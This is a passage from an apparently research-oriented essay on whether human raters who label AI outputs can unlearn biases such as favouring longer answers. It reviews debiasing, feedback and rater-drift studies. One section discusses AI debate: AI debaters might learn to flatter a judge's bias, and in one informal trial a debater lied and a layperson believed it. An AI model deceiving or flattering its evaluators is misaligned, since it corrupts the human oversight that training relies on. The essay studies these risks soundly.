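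Raters may not improve as much. *Developing expert political judgment* criticises earlier research on improving probability judgements for relying on poorly motivated students, one-off tasks and very short training. Calibration is also unusually easy to correct, because one adjustment applies to every question and the person can see the number she is adjusting. A preference label mixes the effect of length with everything else the rater noticed about the two answers.

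### Feedback that makes performance worse

Feedback can also make performance worse. Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, combined 607 estimates of its effect from 23,663 observations. On average, feedback raised performance by 0.41 standard deviations, so the typical person who received it did better than about 66% of those who did not. But it lowered performance in more than a third of cases, and sampling error did not account for this.

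In a later summary, Kluger and DeNisi report no evidence that information about failure and information about success differ in their average effect. The effect of feedback seems to depend more on where it directs people's attention. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* proposes that attention can be on the details of the task, on the effort to do it well, or on the self, and that feedback becomes less effective as attention moves from the task towards the self. The data supported this, but the effect also depended on the type of task in ways that the researchers could not yet explain.

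A developer who shows raters their accuracy and their rank among colleagues therefore takes a risk. In the worked example, two raters score 59.3% and 59.9%, which is almost the same, and a ranking based on 50 check items would be mostly luck. The rater near the bottom learns nothing about how length affects her judgements, but may well start to worry about herself. Telling her which pairs she got wrong because of length would keep her attention on the work.

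Kluger and DeNisi found an average gain of 0.41 standard deviations across many kinds of performance, so the figure should not be read as a reduction in bias. Researchers who measured only raters' accuracy would probably miss even the complete removal of a length bias of 0.5 and conclude that the feedback had failed.

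## Whether a correction lasts and carries over to new cases

Feedback that describes a rater's errors as a pattern may lower her length bias within a day. A developer also needs the lower bias to last for the rest of the rater's contract and to apply to requests unlike the ones she practised on, which psychologists call transfer. A lower b on check items is not enough to show transfer, because the rater may remember the reference answers or may discount length only when she thinks somebody is checking.

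Remembering the answers to repeated check items can make a rater look much less biased than she is. If a developer has only 45 check items, a rater who is given 90 over her contract will see each one twice. Suppose the items are fair and her b stays at 0.5, but she remembers the right answer to half of them the second time. Her accuracy rises from 59.3% to about 80%, the estimate of b falls from 0.5 to 0.37, and the weight she appears to give to quality rises from 0.4 to 1.4. Her supervisor would conclude that she had become a much better judge, although the other 95% of her labels would be as biased as before.

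To rule this out, researchers have to test people on new items. Most of the evidence comes from debiasing training, which teaches people about a bias and how to counter it.

### A game and a video

*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) compared two short forms of this training. Participants in Pittsburgh either watched a 30-minute video or played a computer game for about an hour. The video defined three biases, acted out examples and suggested ways to counter them. The game taught the same material, but players first made decisions that tend to bring out the biases. After each of three levels, players saw how biased their own decisions had been and answered practice questions with immediate feedback.

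The first experiment covered confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes), the fundamental attribution error (blaming people's character for behaviour that their situation explains) and the bias blind spot (thinking oneself less biased than others). The second covered anchoring, judging how likely something is by how typical it looks, and assuming that others think as one does. The researchers tested people before training, immediately after it, and again 8 weeks later in the first experiment or 12 weeks later in the second, using different questions each time. About 240 people completed each laboratory session, and just over 190 of them returned for each follow-up.

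| Fall in overall bias score | Straight after | At follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, game | 46% | 35% |
| First experiment, video | 19% | 20% |
| Second experiment, game | 32% | 24% |
| Second experiment, video | 26% | 19% |

Most of the improvement remained two or three months later, longer than a typical labelling contract lasts. The researchers tentatively credit the game's advantage over the video to personal feedback and practice, but the game also took twice as long and taught some rules of logic and statistics that could have helped. For anchoring, the game did no better than the video.

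Knowing about a bias and avoiding it turned out to be different skills. In the first experiment, people who had watched the video scored higher than the players at recognising examples of the three biases straight afterwards (69 against 59 out of 100), but showed more bias in their own answers. A rater who can explain length bias may still show a lot of it in their own judgements.

The first experiment also tested whether the training transferred to new kinds of problem. The game taught players to avoid confirmation bias in three kinds of problem, and the researchers tested them on those and three others. Straight after the game, players had improved about equally on both sets, by 0.78 standard deviations of the individual changes on the taught problems and 0.79 on the others. Eight weeks later the gains were 0.24 and 0.65. Oddly, the gains faded more on the taught problems, though the researchers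 found no reliable difference between the two sets at follow-up once they allowed for starting scores. But players had clearly learned something more general than the answers to particular puzzles.

Neither experiment had an untrained group, so some of the improvement may come from taking similar tests three times. Participants could also easily guess that the follow-up was testing for bias. Those who did had a reason to look for the trick in each question, which raters don't have when judging ordinary pairs.

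### A test that nobody announced

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, removed that prompt. They offered the missing-neighbour game to graduate students at HEC Paris, a business school, as free training in managerial decisions. The students also had to solve a business case in one of their regular courses. Different staff ran the game and the case, and nobody told the students that the two were connected. The students had booked training sessions on different dates, so some solved the case after playing the game and others before.

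In the case, modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, the student leads a motor racing team and must decide whether to race on a cold day. The prize money favours racing. One graph shows the temperatures at which the team's engines have failed, and it looks inconclusive. A second graph shows the races without failures. Only a student who compares the two will see that the engine is almost certain to fail in the cold, and a student who already wants to race has little reason to compare them.

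In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, 72.2% of the 108 untrained students made the wrong choice, which was to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 trained students. The difference is 13.4 percentage points (95% interval about 2 to 25), which means trained students were 19% less likely to choose wrongly. The journal's current abstract gives this 19% figure. The 2019 printing gave 29%, which still circulates but does not match the percentages.

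Students had chosen their own training dates, so better decision makers may have signed up earlier. The trained students scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking, although the game could have caused this. The difference in decisions remained when Sellier and her colleagues adjusted for that score, grades and work experience. It also remained among the 94 students who had played within three days before or after the case, who were presumably more alike. In that group, 48.0% of trained students chose to race, compared with 72.7% of untrained students.

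It is less clear whether the effect lasted. Of the students who had trained 11 days before the case, 56.8% chose to race, compared with 63.2% of those who had trained six or seven weeks before. Sellier and colleagues found no significant fading between the two groups. However, the group with the longer delay had only 57 students, and the 9-point gap between them and the untrained students has a 95% range from about −6 to 24 points. That range is compatible with the effect having lasted in full and with it having disappeared.

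This is still the most relevant result in the debiasing literature for a developer, because the case resembled a hidden check item of an unfamiliar type. The improvement after an hour or two of training is encouraging, but most of the trained students still got the case wrong.

### Weaker and longer-lasting results

Other trials have mostly found smaller effects. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. In the 41 trials that could be combined, training reduced bias by 0.26 standard deviations compared with control groups (95% range 0.14 to 0.39), which means the typical trained student was less biased than about 60% of untrained students. The true effect may be smaller, because every trial had an unclear or high risk of design flaws and there were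 signs that disappointing results had gone unpublished. The review lists judging by typicality among the biases that seem hard to overcome, but it was one of the easiest to reduce in the Pittsburgh experiments.

There is less evidence on whether training carries over to ordinary life. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, looked for studies that had followed people for at least two weeks or had secretly tested them in a realistic setting different from the training. They found 12 that had followed people for long enough, and only one of these, the study of the racing case, had also tested for transfer in this sense. They concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that such training substantially improves real decisions.

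Several of those 12 studies tested whether repeating the training helps, a question similar to whether repeated sessions help raters. The answer depended on the bias. In two experiments that Korteling and colleagues describe, playing a game twice reduced the bias blind spot more than playing it once when people were tested immediately, but eight weeks later both groups had improved equally. A second session tended to produce a larger or longer-lasting improvement for confirmation bias, but generally added nothing for the fundamental attribution error.

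Dunbar (2017) also found that immediate and delayed feedback worked about equally well, which is surprising given how much Kahneman and Klein stress quick feedback. However, the delay was within a game and the feedback explained the bias, so players did not have to remember each decision and work out for themselves what had gone wrong. Players also learned more from the computer's feedback than from other players' feedback, which may be a minor reason not to leave raters to correct one another.

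The best results come from a much longer course. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) compared 113 students who took a semester of critical thinking at an American university with 284 who took other philosophy courses. The teacher introduced each rule, such as not inferring a cause from a correlation alone, with a case so easy that nearly everyone agreed on it. For the rest of the semester, students met harder cases from many subjects, mixed together so that they had to notice for themselves which rule applied. When they failed to notice, the teacher reminded them of the easy case.

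The method assumes that people often accept the right rule but fail to recognise when it applies. For example, a rater with a length bias might agree that length should not count for its own sake, but not notice when it has affected her judgement.

Students rated how strongly a set of facts supported a conclusion, from 1 (no reason to accept it) to 7 (a very strong reason). Sixteen months after the course, 94 of them answered new questions about the same errors. The table shows how much higher the control students among these 94 rated the faulty arguments than the trained students did.

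| Error | Gap at the end of the course | Gap 16 months later |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring a cause from a correlation | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Ignoring that extreme results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Letting money already spent affect a decision | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| Ignoring better alternatives | 3.1 | 2.6 |

The training made no clear difference to a fifth error, the gambler's fallacy, but few students had made it to begin with. For the other four errors, the gaps were large for a seven-point scale after more than a year. One gap shrank by more than half, so corrections learned in the same way in the same classroom did not last equally well.

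Bishop and colleagues also included two sound arguments to check whether students had merely become harder to convince. The trained students' ratings of these arguments hardly changed over the semester. A test of raters could include pairs in which the longer answer really is better for the same purpose.

The follow-up included only 28 trained students, who had chosen the course themselves. It tested each error with a single question in the same format as before, and one of the researchers taught the course. The training also took a whole semester, which few developers would pay for.

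Most of these participants were students with no experience of making such judgements. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, tested more than half of the people who assess national risks such as floods and pandemics for one European government, along with master's students in related subjects. The analysts showed less confirmation bias than the students and, to the researchers' surprise, this was true even on questions unrelated to risk. The researchers interpret this as a sign that experience reduces bias more broadly than psychologists had thought. But the government may have selected analysts who were already less biased.

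A 40-minute training session, built around the racing case from Paris, then reduced confirmation bias by about the same amount in both groups. On average, though, at least 35% of the analysts' answers were biased both before and after training. The study had no untrained group and no later test. The analysts' opinions of how biased they were had no detectable relation to how biased their answers were, so asking raters whether they have a length bias is unlikely to reveal who has one.

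### Language examiners and appraisers

Examiners who mark speaking and writing tests have a job closer to a rater's. They judge other people's work against written criteria and seldom learn from later events whether a mark was right. Researchers have also been giving them explanatory feedback for decades.

They usually estimate an examiner's bias with a many-facet Rasch model, a relative of the Bradley-Terry model. In one common form, it gives the log-odds that an examiner awards a score of k instead of k − 1:

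ln(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ − c − t(k) − s − e

Here θ is the candidate's ability, c is the difficulty of the criterion (grammar, for instance), and t(k) is the difficulty of the step up to score k. The examiner's severity, s, is how harshly she marks in general, and e is how much harsher she is on this criterion. An examiner with s = 0 and e = 0.5 on grammar marks fairly overall but punishes grammatical mistakes more than her colleagues do.

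Wigglesworth (1993), in *Exploring bias analysis as a tool for improving rater consistency*, used such models on an English speaking test with two versions, one with a live interviewer and one without. She estimated each examiner's bias towards each version and each criterion, and showed the examiner the results. The examiners then marked a further round of the test, and she repeated the analysis. Studies of raters need this kind of design because examiners have no reference answers to remember when they mark new performances, and the analysis measures a change in bias rather than in accuracy or agreement.

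Comparing examiners before and after feedback cannot separate the effect of feedback from that of practice, because they mark more tests in the meantime. Huang and Chen, in *Individualized feedback to raters in language assessment*, dealt with this by randomly assigning 93 people with no marking experience to receive individual feedback once, twice or not at all. They report a significant reduction with feedback. All the participants were beginners, so the result provides little evidence about whether feedback can undo a habit an examiner has had for years.

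How much of this applies to preference labels depends on which of the examiner's two terms the feedback changes. Severity disappears when a rater compares two answers, because she marks both of them down by the same amount:

(θ(A) − s) − (θ(B) − s) = θ(A) − θ(B)

Feedback that makes a harsh examiner more lenient would therefore not help a person who only chooses between answers, although it would help one who scores answers singly. The term e does not cancel in the same way. If a rater gives extra credit for a feature that A has and B lacks, her choices shift towards A, as happens with length bias. Studies of examiners therefore need to show whether e moved towards zero, which a reported reduction in "rater effects" as a whole does not establish.

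This feedback also has the main weakness of agreement feedback, because the model estimates each examiner's severity and bias relative to the other examiners. If all of them reward long answers equally, the model attributes the extra marks to the candidates or to an easy criterion, and its estimate of each examiner's bias, e, is zero. An examiner who had lost this bias would be told that she was unusually harsh on long answers.

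Managers who appraise employees can have a similar problem, and one remedy is to train them to apply a common standard. In a 1994 review of rater training, Woehr and Huffcutt concluded that people who learn to apply experts' standards give ratings closer to those of experts, according to Volkov, Chang and colleagues (2014). Volkov and colleagues propose a cheap version for examiners of a Canadian English test that immigration officials rely on. The examiners would compare their scores with experts' scores online. Comparison with experts, unlike comparison with colleagues, can correct a bias that all the trainees share, provided that the experts do not share it too.

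Of these tasks, marking language tests is the most like preference labelling. Both involve quick judgements of other people's words, and the judge has no stake in who does well. The racing case is less similar because a careful reader can work out the right decision from the data provided. But examiners have an easier job than raters in one respect, because they mark answers to a limited set of tasks against fixed criteria, while a rater may go from a medical question to a poem to a piece of code within ten minutes. A correction that lasts from one round of a speaking test to the next has therefore been tested on a much narrower range of cases than a rater would face.

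### Learning and being watched

A rater can also improve without learning anything, by taking more care when she knows she is being watched. Sellier and colleagues list this possibility, known as the Hawthorne effect, among the worst outcomes that critics of debiasing training have suggested. List's 2011 experiment raises a similar doubt because it rewarded participants for trading.

Suppose a rater can recognise check items, perhaps because they are unusually tidy, and discounts length only on those. Her b is 0.1 on the check items, which make up 5% of her labels, and 0.5 on the rest. Her supervisor sees that b on the check items has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1 and reports that feedback has removed 80% of the bias. Her average b over all labels is 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.48, so the bias in the data has fallen by 4%.

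Check items that look familiar may remind a rater of her training even if she isn't cheating, much as a questionnaire about biases reminds people of a game about biases they have just played.

To find out what has changed, a developer can mix in hidden items that look like ordinary work, use new ones each time, and continue after raters know that feedback has stopped. The table shows what to expect in four cases if b was 0.5 before the feedback.

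| What has changed | Old check items | New items she recognises as checks | New hidden items | New hidden items after she knows checking has stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She remembers the answers | b falls | No change | No change | No change |
| She is careful when she spots a check | b falls | b falls | No change | No change |
| She is careful as long as any label may be a check | b falls | b falls | b falls | b returns to 0.5 |
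| She has learned a general correction | b falls | b falls | b falls | b stays low |

The developer would need to average over many raters, since each one sees few hidden items. If each rater judges 20 pairs of equal quality before the feedback and 20 afterwards, the average change in b across 50 raters has a standard error of about 0.09, which is small enough to distinguish a fall of 0.4 from no change. The comparison has to use the same raters before and after the feedback to rule out selection.

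A developer who plans to keep checking raters' work may not mind whether they have learned or are only being careful, because the labels are equally good either way. But checking is a kind of incentive and, like money, does little to correct a bias the rater has never noticed.

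## What has been measured in people who rate text and AI outputs

Studies of examiners, students and risk analysts provide only indirect evidence about the people who label AI outputs, whom researchers have seldom studied directly. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell called for such research in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They argued that developers who train AI systems on human judgements need to know how good those judgements are, and can find out only through experiments on people.

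Irving and Askell focused mainly on debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue over the answer to a question and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. A biased judge could still reach fair verdicts if she changes her mind when a debater points out the bias. But if she likes to hear her bias confirmed, she would reward the debaters for confirming it, and training would make them do so more often. They suspected that debate improves on the judgement of judges above some threshold of ability and magnifies the faults of those below it, but they called this only an intuition.

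Several of their questions apply equally to preference labels: how well people judge without training, whether researchers can pick out good judges without already knowing the right answers, whether skill at judging one subject carries over to others, and whether practice or training improves it. They were encouraged by forecasting tournaments, where some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals and stayed accurate for years. Brief training in probability had also improved forecasters' accuracy one or two years later.

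Irving and Askell proposed starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge does not, and only then moving to questions of value, where nobody can check the verdict. Their informal trials suggest that misunderstanding, as well as bias, can lead a judge to the wrong verdict. In one debate about theoretical computer science, a layperson misunderstood the question and so believed the debater who was lying. The honest debater did not realise she had misunderstood and never corrected her. Irving and Askell avoided the problem in the next debate by letting the judge ask questions throughout. A rater who misreads her instructions could make the same mistake for weeks, and feedback about length or tone would not help her.

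### Training people to follow a rule

The most direct experiments on training people to give preference labels used a driving game. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to get people to choose the way a reward-learning algorithm assumes they do. Every such algorithm assumes some way that people turn what they want into choices, called a preference model. The Bradley-Terry formula, which converts scores into choice probabilities, is part of a preference model. When people compare sequences of actions, the algorithm also needs an assumption about what they count towards each sequence's score.

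Participants saw pairs of short paths that a delivery vehicle had taken across a grid, and chose between them. Each move lost one point, a coin earned one point and reaching the destination earned 50. The researchers taught everyone these values beforehand. Judging by *partial return* means adding up the points along a path, while judging by *regret* means working out how many points the path's decisions lost compared with the best possible play.

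The two rules can disagree sharply. Suppose the destination is six moves away, so the best possible total is 50 − 6 = 44. Path A goes three moves in the wrong direction and picks up a coin, and path B goes three moves straight towards the destination.

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Points earned along the path (partial return) | −2 | −3 |
| Best further score from where the path ends | 41 | 47 |
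| Best possible total | 39 | 44 |
| Regret (44 minus that total) | 5 | 0 |

If the logistic formula describes people's choices, people who judge by partial return will pick A 73.1% of the time, because A's partial return is one point higher, while people who judge by regret will pick A 0.7% of the time.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of getting people to choose between paths by a given rule, either partial return or regret. They showed some participants each path's partial return or regret. They trained others to calculate one of these quantities, using a worked example and practice with feedback. For a third set, they changed only the question they asked. Each experiment had a control group that received no such help, and the researchers measured how well the intended rule predicted each group's choices.

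| What the researchers did | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the quantity on screen | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Trained people, then tested them in the same game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Trained people, then tested them in a new game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Changed the question | 9 | Small (p < 0.05) | Not significant |

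People used the numbers on the screen without being told to. But a developer could not show raters such numbers in practice, because a developer who knew the true value of each answer would not need raters. Training is the practical option, and it changed people's choices immediately. However, the question that the trained groups answered when choosing was also worded differently, which may explain some of the change.

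The statistical evidence is weaker than it appears in the table. In the training experiments, ten people in each group judged 50 pairs of paths each, and the tests compare individual choices. About 500 choices from ten people carry less information than 500 choices from 500 people, so two or three very diligent participants could account for much of a difference between groups. The researchers also replaced anyone who failed an attention and comprehension check, so the results describe people who understood the game and who may be easier to train than an ordinary team of raters.

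In the new game, which had different point values, participants judged the paths of a spaceship. Those who had learned to add up points still applied that rule, but the choices of those who had learned to calculate regret matched regret no more closely than the control group's did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, because regret is harder to work out and the people who had to do so reported more trouble concentrating and following the rule. There was also less room for improvement, because people with no training already chose largely by regret.

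This gives some reason to expect that a simple correction will carry over to new material more easily than a laborious one. "Do not reward length for its own sake" is a simple instruction, but a rater has no obvious way to check whether length has affected her impression of an answer, whereas a participant who has learned to add up points can check whether she has done so.

The experiments also show that conformity is a poor substitute for accuracy. The researchers used each group's choices to train a reward function, then checked how well a vehicle guided by that function performed. In the original game, the vehicle drove better when people had been trained to go by regret. Training people to go by partial return made their choices fit the algorithm's assumptions more closely, but the resulting reward functions did worse than those from the control group. In the new game, regret training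 led to better reward functions even though it had not measurably changed people's conformity to the rule. With groups this small, some of these differences may be chance.

Changing the question had a small and sometimes unexpected effect. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved choices slightly towards partial return. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where the vehicle ended up. This moved choices significantly towards regret, which was not the rule the researchers intended. A developer who rewords instructions to remove one bias should therefore check for others.

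In these experiments, the researchers taught participants a rule and measured how closely they followed it soon afterwards, in a game where everyone knew what each event was worth. The researchers did not bring them back for later sessions. This training did not remove anyone's bias in the sense that matters for a reward model. The researchers also point out that the rules differ only for sequences of decisions, while most preference labels for language models concern a single answer.

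### Learning to recognise machine-written text

Researchers can give accurate feedback on every judgement of whether a person or a machine wrote a text, because the question has a definite answer. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) did this with 254 native Czech speakers in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the first part of various human texts, from fiction to blogs, and asked it to continue each in the same style. Participants then saw two passages of about 100 words side by side, one from GPT-4o's continuation and one from the human author's. They said which was easier to read, which a human had written and how confident they were.

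Each participant judged 17 such pairs, plus three as attention checks. The researchers randomly assigned people to learn whether they had been right either after every pair or only at the end, without explaining the answers or pointing out clues. The group with immediate feedback became significantly more accurate, and its members' confidence came to match their accuracy more closely. People without immediate feedback made the most errors when they felt most confident, a problem that largely disappeared in the other group. Because assignment was random and both groups practised on the same kind of material, neither selection nor practice alone can explain the difference.

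The result is unexpected because Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that people benefit from outcome feedback, yet these participants improved within 17 pairs. One likely reason is that they began with mistaken beliefs about machine-written text, including how rigid its style is and how easily it reads. People who are repeatedly wrong when they feel sure have clear evidence that their method is faulty. A rater with a moderate length bias gets no such evidence, because she scores almost the same as an unbiased colleague on fair check items.

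These mistaken beliefs still resemble a length bias in that many people treat a surface feature as a sign of something it does not reliably indicate. Milička and colleagues conclude that feedback helped correct such misconceptions, which makes theirs the most encouraging study of people judging AI text. It suggests that people can revise a shared misreading of style without being told what the mistake is, if the feedback is immediate and covers every judgement.

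Few raters get feedback of that kind. If 5% of the pairs a rater labels are check items, she has to label 340 pairs to get as much feedback as these participants got from 17. At 60 pairs a day, that takes almost six working days, with an average of 19 unchecked judgements between one piece of feedback and the next.

The machine-written passages also all came from one model, GPT-4o (2024), given the same instructions each time. Participants may have learned to recognise only that model's style and have no advantage with text from another. The experiment did not test them again later or without feedback. Milička and colleagues cite Clark and colleagues (2021), who found that people had more trouble detecting text from GPT-3 than from its predecessor, GPT-2. If the clues change with each generation of models, people will have to keep learning new ones.

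Clark and colleagues tried to train people before the task began. One group read instructions about which clues were useful or misleading, another saw examples with the clues explained, and a third compared pairs of correctly labelled texts with explanations. According to Milička and colleagues, all three groups improved somewhat, but the improvement was significant only in the group that saw examples. This fits the finding from the critical thinking course that people can accept a rule and still fail to notice when it applies.

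Professional experience seems to help much less. Milička and colleagues describe a study in which teachers tried to tell pupils' English essays from machine-written ones. New teachers generally could not. Experienced teachers did slightly better with good essays but failed with weak ones, apparently because they did not expect a machine to write badly. Both groups were overconfident. This is what one would expect on the conditional view, because a teacher can mark essays for twenty years without ever learning for certain who wrote them. However, the study compared different people, so it cannot show what any teacher learned or failed to learn.

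### How consistent raters are with themselves

Before researchers can say that a rater's judgement has changed, they need to know how much her labels vary when nothing has changed. Part of this variation comes from the way developers ask for the label. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) gave 33 computer science students an hour of interactive training. The students then judged the same 720 pairs of answers from a public preference dataset in two tasks, at different times and in a different order. In one task, they scored each answer on its own from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw two answers to the same request and chose the better one, or neither.

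Dsouza and Kovatchev then turned each student's separate scores into choices by treating the higher-scored answer as the preferred one. These choices matched the same student's direct choices in 60% of cases, barely more than the 59% agreement between two different students who both chose directly.

That overstates the inconsistency a little. In many of the mismatches, the student had no preference in one of the tasks. If those count as agreement, students matched themselves in 88% of cases and each other in 81%. A statistic that accounts for chance agreement and the size of the disagreement gives 0.50 within the same student and 0.40 between students. So people have some stable views of their own, but changing the form of the question hides many of them.

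Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that the items on which students strongly disagreed overlapped by only about a quarter between the two formats. They conclude that the tasks may measure related but different things. If a developer changes the interface halfway through a contract, raters' labels could therefore shift even if their judgement has not changed, and the developer could easily attribute the shift to training.

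### Drift without feedback

Raters may also change with practice without being taught. The usual way to measure this drift is to show people some earlier items again without telling them. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) used this method in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, a study of a stylistic habit of AI systems. They studied sentences that use "rather than" to contrast a claim with something it is not. Two of the researchers each read 1,000 such sentences from scientific papers, without knowing which papers they came from, and marked each one as annoying or legitimate, or said they were unsure.

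The annotators labelled two batches of sentences on different days. In each batch, 40 early sentences reappeared later under new identifiers, which gave 80 hidden repeats per annotator. The same people later labelled another set that mixed human and AI-written papers. The table shows the results for the repeats, followed by the share of sentences from 2026 papers that each annotator found annoying.

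| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden repeats with the same label | 61 of 80 | 67 of 80 |
| Changed to annoying | 3 | 2 |
| Changed from annoying | 4 | 0 |
| Annoying, first batch | 11.5% | 5.6% |
| Annoying, second batch | 11.6% | 10.0% |
| Annoying, later set | 17.9% | 5.0% |

The hidden repeats show no sign of a consistent drift, but they could only have revealed a large one. Annotator 1 changed her mind about annoyance seven times, and the standard test would have detected a drift only if all seven changes had gone in the same direction. The repeats also fell within a single batch, so they could not reveal a change from one day to another. Annotator 2's rate was steady within each batch but nearly doubled between the two. A developer who repeats items only within a session could miss a change like this.

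Annotator 1 found a larger share of sentences annoying in the later set than in the earlier one, while annotator 2 found a smaller share. The two sets came from different papers, so drift may not be the only cause. If drift is the cause, the two annotators drifted in opposite directions, and their drifts would partly cancel when a developer combines their labels. Two people are far too few to show whether annotators usually drift in opposite directions.

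Annotator 1 reported that the construction as a whole annoyed her more as she met it more often, and that she began to recognise particular versions of it that had not stood out at first. The data may reflect this. In the first batch, the subject of the main clause was "we" in 17% of the sentences she found annoying and 12% of those she accepted. In the second batch, the figures were 41% and 13%. Her overall rate of annoyance did not change, but she seemed to be reacting to something new. Zamaraeva and colleagues tested about 640 grammatical patterns, so this one may have turned up by chance. Still, it illustrates how the weight a person gives to one feature, like b in the worked example, can change while her overall rate stays the same.

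Drift of this kind might even reduce a bias. Psychologists have found that people often come to like things they encounter repeatedly, but that the effect weakens and can reverse after many exposures. A rater may be impressed by headings and bullet points at first and tired of them after three thousand answers. Her formatting bias would then fall without feedback or any improvement in her judgement, and she could eventually start to penalise useful lists. Nobody seems to have tested this on raters. Zamaraeva and colleagues did find that the judges behind several preference datasets, some of them people and some AI models, favour answers containing the contrastive construction. They conjecture that judges who compare single answers have no chance to notice how tiresome a phrase becomes across a long text.

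The mixture of items can also change how people label. Zamaraeva and colleagues kept some sentences from 2019 papers in the second batch because earlier research had found that people apply a category more or less readily depending on how common it is in what they see. If an AI system improves during a contract and bad answers become rare, raters may begin to call middling answers bad. Their labels would then be stricter even though they had learned nothing.

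These results come from two experts who wrote the paper and expected the newer sentences to annoy them more. They rated how annoying single sentences were. The results are useful mainly for showing how to measure drift. A study of whether raters learn from feedback would need a comparison group that does the same work for the same time without feedback. Otherwise, researchers could mistake boredom, irritation or a change in the material for the effect of training.

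### Shared strain as a possible cause

Drift affects a reward model most when many raters drift the same way at the same time. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that stressful working conditions could cause such shared drift in two ways. Raters may still be strained from safety work, in which they classify violent or abusive material, when they move to preference labelling. Or the conversations they label for preference may themselves be about self-harm, abuse or grief.

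They describe the effect with a simple mixture. Let p₀ be the chance that an unstrained rater prefers a certain answer, f the share of labels that people give under strain, and δ the amount by which strain changes that chance. The share of all labels that favour the answer is then

p = p₀ + f × δ

If a fifth of the labels come from strained raters and strain raises the chance of a given label by 15 percentage points, the overall rate of that label shifts by 3 points. Hiring more people under the same conditions does not reduce this shift. It also adds less information than a developer might expect, because people who share a manager, a schedule and a stream of upsetting material tend to make similar errors. If raters work in groups of 200 with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, the standard formula from survey statistics implies that 1,000 raters provide only as much information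 as about 48 independent ones.

All these values are illustrative, and nobody has measured the correlation among raters. The evidence for strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, where reporters and researchers have documented repeated exposure to disturbing material, high workloads and little support. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence of such a change in people who give preference labels.

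Their hypothesis predicts that labels will drift as raters spend longer on the task, that the drift will be greatest on distressing topics, and that raters who share working conditions will drift together. If labels stay stable once researchers account for the topic, the version of the AI system and changes to the instructions, the hypothesis loses support. The pilot study they propose would not settle whether the hypothesis is correct, because it examines the answers of publicly available AI models and includes no raters. A direct test would compare people's labels under neutral and stressful conditions, which they note would need ethical review.

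If the hypothesis is right and distressing conversations become more common during a contract, raters may increasingly favour validating answers while their training teaches them to resist unwarranted agreement. In a study of feedback, the two effects could cancel out, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the training had failed.

### A gap that developers could fill

No published study seems to estimate length bias, or bias towards agreement, in the same raters over repeated sessions with feedback. Existing studies cover training, immediate feedback and repeated sessions separately.

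Outside researchers would find it hard to fill the gap from public preference datasets. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, these normally contain the requests, answers and labels, and often the time of each label, but do not reliably identify the rater. Without rater identities, nobody can tell whether a falling average means that people learned or that different people did the later work. Public sources also rarely report what else the raters had been working on. The developers and their vendors hold records of individual ratings over time, and could look for a change in b without collecting new data.

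Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their judgements when they believed an AI system would learn from them, sometimes overriding their own view to teach it a norm they thought desirable. Volunteers who know their choices won't train a system may therefore show a different bias from working raters who know theirs will, which is another reason to study both groups.

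A new experiment need not be large. Researchers could recruit as many people as Milička and colleagues did, give half of them feedback about length, and then ask everyone to choose between the answers in 17 new pairs of equal quality but different length. Each group would supply about 2,160 labels. The difference in b between the groups would have a standard error of about 0.06, or slightly more because people differ in how biased they are. A fall in b from 0.5 to 0.25 would be about four times that standard error. The researchers could invite the same people back each week to see whether the difference lasted. Finding pairs of equal quality would be harder, because someone would have to judge the answers' quality first.

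## What raters' feedback treats as the right answer

Whoever chooses the pairs of equal quality for such an experiment is also making a judgement, and may have a length bias of their own. The same problem affects all feedback on preference labels. Feedback on check items can only move raters towards the reference answers, so if those answers are biased, raters who learn perfectly will acquire the bias too.

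### Facts, guidelines and tastes

Some labels depend on a fact that can be checked, such as whether a program runs, a sum is right or a cited article exists. A developer can get the right answer from a computer or a library catalogue, and the length of the response doesn't affect it. But the fact often settles only part of the comparison. If two programs both run, the choice may depend on which is easier to read, and an article may exist without supporting the claim it is cited for. If a rater always prefers the longer of two working programs, telling her that both run won't correct her bias.

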